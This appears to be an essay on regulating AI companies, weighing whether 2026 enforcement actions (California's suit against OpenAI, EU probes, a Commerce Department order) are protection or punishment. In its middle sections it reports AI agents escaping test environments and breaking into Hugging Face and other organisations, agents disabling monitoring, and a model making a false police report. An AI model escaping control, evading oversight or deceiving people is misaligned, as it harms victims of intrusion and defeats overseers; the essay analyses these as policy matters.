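| HPE settlement (2025) | Yes, but officials could drop the case instead | The judge approved it |
| Qualcomm's fine in China (2015) | No, unless the company sued | Qualcomm paid |

Several governments have pursued Qualcomm under loosely worded antitrust laws, which allows a rough comparison between countries, though the governments did not all object to the same conduct. In the United States, the FTC won at trial but lost on appeal in 2020. In the European Union, whose treaty forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position, a court cancelled a fine of €997 million in 2022 and upheld nearly all of a separate fine of €242 million in 2024. Qualcomm fought in the places where it could hope for an impartial hearing, with mixed results.

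An independent agency could protect companies too, but American agencies have become less independent, which makes the courts more important. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

Independent judges do little to restrain officials if they have no test that the government can fail. In 1966 the Supreme Court sided with the government against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had only 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that the only consistency he could find in merger cases was that "the Government always wins". By 2025 the government could not count on winning against a merger that would create a company with 27% of its market. Congress had not rewritten the statute's main test in the meantime,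 and judges were no more independent, but they had become more demanding about the economic evidence. Precision therefore does matter, but it came from later judges rather than the legislature. A state attorney general who enforces a new AI law must also go to court, but the judge will have no such body of decisions to apply.

The main evidence against the hypothesis is that investigations cost money long before any judge rules. The most that a company should be willing to pay for a settlement is roughly:

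cost of fighting + chance of losing × loss if it loses

Suppose a merger is worth $1 billion to a company, a court fight would cost $150 million in fees and delay, and the company has a 10% chance of losing. It should accept any settlement that costs less than $250 million. Even if it were certain to win, it should pay up to $150 million to settle. A fair court and a clear law can reduce the chance of losing, but neither removes the cost of fighting. In October 1978, more than six years after the first suits against the networks, Kelleher (1978) wrote in *United States v. CBS Inc* that the remaining cases "sadly, continue to crawl" towards trial. The cases never reached trial because CBS and ABC settled in 1980.

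Courts can't easily make officials pursue a good case, as under California's SB 53. AT&T could make the government prove its claims, but the businesses that may pay more for wireless networks after HPE's merger could not force the government to prove its claims against that deal, and neither could Judge Pitts.

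## Telling punishment from protection, and safeguards against misuse

Nixon discussed his motives on tape, but few officials leave such a record. Outsiders usually see much the same things whether a government is punishing an AI company or protecting the public: a letter or a lawsuit, a warning about danger, and a company that objects. They can still ask whether officials would have done the same to a company they liked. Six signs help answer that question, though each can mislead.

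| Mark | How a sound action can fail it | How a punitive action can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials treat rivals with the same risk alike | The agency has staff for one case and starts with the worst | Officials choose a fault that only the disliked company has |
| The remedy fits the stated danger | Nothing narrower is technically possible | Officials ask for a modest fix and let the cost of the investigation do the damage |
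| Officials put their findings in writing | The danger is hours away, or the details would help attackers | Lawyers write a respectable justification after the decision |
| The company can respond first | A warning would give it time to destroy evidence | Officials hold a meeting with their minds made up |
| Officials talk about the danger, not the company's opinions | A blunt official insults a company that really is careless | Officials keep quiet |
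| The measure ends once the danger is fixed | Nobody can fix the danger, as when thieves have copied a model | Officials lift the measure in return for unrelated concessions |

### Why no single mark is enough

How much a failure proves depends on how often honest officials fail in the same way. In terms of odds:

odds of punishment afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of punitive actions that fail the mark ÷ share of sound actions that fail it)

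Suppose, for illustration, that one enforcement action in ten is punitive and that 60% of punitive actions lack written findings. Suppose also that only 5% of sound actions lack them when officials had months to prepare. Missing findings are then 12 times as common among punitive actions as among sound ones, so their absence raises the odds of punishment from 1 to 9 to 12 to 9, or from a 10% chance to 57%. In an emergency, perhaps 40% of sound actions lack findings, and the same omission raises the chance only from 10% to 14%.

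Counting procedural failures can mislead too, because they often have a common cause. An official with one night to act will probably skip the findings, the warning to the company and the check on its rivals, so all three omissions may prove little more than one would. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 had all three faults and followed a 24-hour scramble. Officials' conduct after the rush is better evidence of their motives. Haste explains why the letter of June 12 gave no details of the danger, but not why the department left no public written record over the next 18 days.

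An official who attacks a company's opinions while imposing a sanction gives a judge good reason to suspect the motive. But the absence of such remarks is almost no evidence that the motive was proper, since any official with a competent lawyer can avoid making them.

### California's suit over the July break-in

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack, and the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and much looser laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unfair" is at least as open-ended as "reasonable care". The other law lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly anything harmful enough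 to affect a whole community. California's legislature chose a narrow AI law, but its Attorney General still sued an AI company under broad general laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested models with advanced hacking skills in a flawed environment, after deliberately leaving out safeguards that it builds into its public products. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*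 (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other places the agents reached, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and records of other organisations' employees.

California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. As with SB 53, the penalty depends largely on what counts as one violation. It would be $200,000 if a judge counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading promise.

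OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

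The objection about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude broke into three organisations during testing. Earlier in November, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. If the groups' legal theory is sound, Bonta could have sued Anthropic as well.

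The state can point to differences. OpenAI's agents mounted a long, coordinated attack that the company failed to notice, and the state says the company then obstructed the investigation. OpenAI had also made promises specifically to California. When it restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's Office secured concessions that included a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

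The figure of 80 is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because it came out of the state's own investigation, and a company that nobody has questioned would have no such figure. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and only general monitoring of the rest of the industry. But Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). A later suit against Anthropic, or a reasoned decision not to bring one, would do a lot to answer OpenAI's objection.

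Party politics does not explain the choice of target. Bonta is a Democrat, but Alabama's Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, had subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the same attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General's Office, also under a Republican, described a coalition of states that saw an "imminent risk of substantial harm". Agreement across parties doesn't prove that OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals. Attorneys general run for election, and suing the maker of ChatGPT attracts more attention than suing a company few voters have heard of. That incentive could produce unequal treatment even without any intent to retaliate.

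The suit does better on the other criteria. OpenAI received a subpoena weeks beforehand and can defend itself before a judge orders anything. The state has put its allegations in writing, though it still has to prove them. Bonta's harshest remarks are about how the company tests its models. He said at a press conference that OpenAI "disregarded public safety" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*), and wrote in a newsletter that it "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Both accusations concern safety, whereas Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "ideology".

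An order to contain and monitor test agents would fit the danger closely. Taking OpenAI's profits is harder to judge, because nobody has shown how much the company earned by testing carelessly. It is also too early to know whether the measure would end once OpenAI fixed the problem. In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But in October it disclosed that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, so California had reason to think the danger remained. If the judge orders "adequate safeguards" with no end date, OpenAI could depend for years on the goodwill of whoever is Attorney General.

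Overall, the suit looks much more like protection than punishment. The serious open question is what California will do about OpenAI's rivals.

### The Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission has contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the same summer's incidents. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing their replies. Neither company immediately commented to Bloomberg, and their replies to the Commission are not public.

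The legal basis is the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. The Commission suspects that the companies failed in that duty when their agents escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations, and it wants to know whether any victims were in the EU. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the Act for these models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office had begun with the leading developers worldwide and that the subjects included security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

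The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is reasonable for a model that the company already sells or is about to sell, because buyers have an interest in how it behaved in tests. It is weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory except by escaping.

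If the Commission adopts the wider reading, the companies may complain that they had no notice of it. That complaint would be about fair warning rather than favouritism, which would be hard to show because the Commission wrote to both companies about the same kind of failure. Both are American, so a critic might ask whether the Commission would have pressed a European developer as hard. To make that comparison, the critic would need to find a European developer whose agents had also broken into somebody's computers.

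The Commission has also let the companies respond before accusing them of anything, and Virkkunen's public remarks concerned security and oversight. The Commission hasn't yet proposed a remedy or published findings, so three of the marks can't be applied: the fit of the remedy, the written findings and the end of the measure. A fine of up to 3% of annual sales for a research accident might be excessive even if the Commission treated both companies the same way.

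The Commission's equal approach so far shows that a regulator can question more than one company at once about the same danger. It does not prove that California was biased, because sending two sets of questions is much cheaper than preparing two lawsuits, and the Commission may still close one investigation and fine the other company.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Lawmakers can turn each of the six marks into a legal requirement. A duty of equal treatment would require an agency to identify other companies with the same risk before acting against one, and to explain what it is doing about them. Bonta could meet such a duty by asking every large developer how often it has lost control of its agents. But officials can escape the duty by pointing to some difference between the companies, as they can in court. They can also comply by imposing the same groundless order on every company.

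Graded remedies help a measure fit the danger, and Rasser proposes four levels. A narrow way around a model's safeguards might call for a patch and monitoring. If a model gave wrongdoers moderate help, the government could require narrower access and more detailed logs. A high-risk capability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The scale fails if officials can declare the lower levels useless without saying why, as Hegseth did with milder alternatives to the supply chain label. A better statute would require the official to name the alternatives and explain why each was inadequate.

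Written findings commit officials to their reasons, so lawyers can't substitute better ones later. Judge Lin could discount one of the government's later arguments against Anthropic because it wasn't in Michael's memo. But Michael wrote that memo after Hegseth had announced the decision. Findings are much better evidence of motive if officials must finish them before announcing a decision, and if the public gets an unclassified summary when the details are secret.

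Prior notice gives a company the chance to correct mistakes, such as the technical error in Michael's memo. In an emergency, officials may be able to give only a few hours' notice, with a fuller hearing within days. But notice also allows time for private bargaining, in which a company may offer officials things that have nothing to do with the danger. Publishing whatever the company promised would make such bargains easier to spot.

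Limits on political contact make it harder for a president or governor to choose enforcement targets. Since the 1970s, most US administrations have restricted which White House staff may discuss particular cases with the Justice Department. Congress could apply a similar restriction to AI regulators and require a public log of contacts. Failure to disclose a contact would need to carry a penalty. Judge Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose contacts with officials but still approved its settlement. A strict ban on contact could block useful warnings, such as a call from a company that has found a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model. It would be better to allow such calls, record them, and pass the evidence to technical staff.

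With an expiry date, officials must justify a measure again or let it lapse. But each renewal gives them a new chance to extract something from the company, and if renewals become routine, the date has little effect. Thirty days is a common limit for a temporary order, but it would not have shortened the June shutdown, which ended after 18 days. There also needs to be an exception for lasting dangers, which could require new evidence so that officials can't just repeat their old findings.

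Safe harbours protect a company by treating stated conduct as compliance. If the law says a developer meets its testing duty by completing a named set of tests, an official who dislikes the developer can't demand more. But large companies may influence which tests are listed, and new kinds of model will make some tests useless, as has happened with the compute threshold. As the California suit shows, a safe harbour in an AI law also would not protect a developer from claims under the Unfair Competition Law or the law of nuisance unless the legislature said so. Extending it that far would be risky, because a company could then endanger people in ways the tests didn't cover without being liable under those laws.

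Outside auditors can support equal treatment by asking every company the same questions, and they can provide evidence that officials did not write. But an auditor that depends on a few large developers for its fees has reason to please them, and one that competes with them has a different conflict of interest. Randomly assigning auditors from an approved list would reduce the dependence on particular developers. It would help less with a shortage of auditors who understand the models, since people with that knowledge have often worked for the companies they would examine.

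Prompt court review can enforce all the other safeguards if a judge has findings to examine and can suspend the measure. Courts can act quickly. Lin issued a temporary order in March, within weeks of Anthropic's suit, though her main ruling took until August. But Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, and judges defer more to officials on national security. Some companies won't sue officials whose approval they need for their next product. Review would protect these companies better if customers could sue too, as Legion LegalTech tried to do in June.

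### Three proposals and the facts of June 2026

The main proposals for the United States differ in how they combine these safeguards and in how much power they would give the government. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If somebody reported an acute threat from a model already on sale, the agency would conduct a 72-hour emergency review. It could then impose a temporary remedy, but would have to obtain independent validation and issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

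In June this procedure would have sent Amazon's findings to technical staff instead of the Treasury Secretary. The staff could have checked whether other models produced the same results, as Anthropic says they did. Rasser argues that 72 hours is long enough for a serious review because the agency would be checking one specific claim against earlier tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body on which he would build the agency, has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024.

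The procedure might not have been faster, since an emergency order could last about a month before the written determination, longer than the actual shutdown. The scale of remedies would probably have helped most, because a narrow flaw would have led to a patch and monitoring while Fable stayed available. But if David Sacks was right that the flaw came close to a working cyberweapon, leaving the model up during a 72-hour review might have been a serious mistake. Rasser's plan would be stronger if it allowed a very short suspension while the agency checked the claim.

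It is doubtful that fixed, staggered terms would protect the agency's leaders from political pressure, as Rasser hopes they would. FTC commissioners also serve fixed terms, yet their agency now answers to the White House. Published findings and court review would probably protect companies better, because they don't depend on a president tolerating an independent official.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar power in an essay days before the June order. Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that present "unacceptable risks" in light of a third-party assessment. Amodei also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process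 grounded in technical facts.

The June order shows why Amodei's proposal depends on safeguards. Lutnick's legal authority already included the words "unacceptable risk", and Amazon was, in a sense, a third party that had assessed the model. A statute with only those two elements would have given the government firmer grounds for doing much the same thing. Congress would also have to define which risks are unacceptable, exclude assessors that compete with the developer or invest in it, and make officials compare the model with others on sale. Under those conditions, the government might have found it hard to justify stopping Fable while leaving GPT-5.5 alone.

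The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distrusts any government power to approve AI models. It predicts that an agency deciding which models are safe enough to release "would likely punish politically disfavored companies", much as it thinks a drug regulator could order extra reviews for political reasons. It considers the danger greater for AI because models produce speech. By this argument, the power itself is the problem, and better procedures would only make officials' use of it look more legitimate.

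The events of June support part of this argument. The administration had already fallen out with the company that received an order backed by penalties, and another article from the Cato Institute argues that treating similar cases alike would have meant sending letters to other labs. But officials had no approval power to misuse in June. They used an emergency export power, and they also pressed OpenAI, with which they were on better terms, to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Cato concludes that this improvised process was in some ways worse than formal licensing, which would at least have required published reasons and allowed an appeal. It wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and sets firm limits on regulators. That puts Cato closer to Rasser than its prediction suggests, although Cato would give officials much less to approve.

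Regular approvals would make favouritism easier to detect than a rarely used emergency power would, an advantage that Cato overlooks. If eight developers each submitted three models a year, the agency would make 24 decisions, and outsiders could compare how long each company waited and what conditions it received. An emergency power that officials use once gives outsiders nothing to compare. Researchers could measure favouritism in tariff exemptions only because officials had decided thousands of requests and the results were public. Twenty-four decisions a year is a small sample, so a careful official could hide a modest bias for a long time, but a company that always waited twice as long as its rivals would notice.

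Cato also expects large companies to capture a regulator, meaning it would come to serve their interests. These companies can pay for months of review, hire the agency's former staff and help write its tests. A startup with one product and six months of cash might not survive a delay that a large company would barely notice. Rasser replies that capture already happened in June, when a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown. He would fund the agency from taxes rather than industry fees, make staff wait before taking industry jobs, and accredit several competing evaluators.

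His reply is partly right, but he overstates it when he calls the risk of capture "strictly less" under an agency than under the present system. A chief executive could still call a cabinet secretary after Congress created the agency, and large companies would also gain a permanent institution to influence. Amazon's report may not be an example of capture. As Anthropic's investor and supplier, Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown, and it may simply have found a flaw and reported it. Rasser's proposal would reduce the danger to small firms if the 30-day review applied only to models with capabilities that an agency had already shown to be dangerous.

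A new process would also need to replace the old powers. Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits". If Congress created Rasser's agency but left Commerce free to send another export letter about the same model, an administration that disliked the agency's findings could ignore them. Congress could prevent this by making the new process the only way to restrict a model's release on safety grounds, but officials might then lack the powers they needed in an unforeseen emergency.
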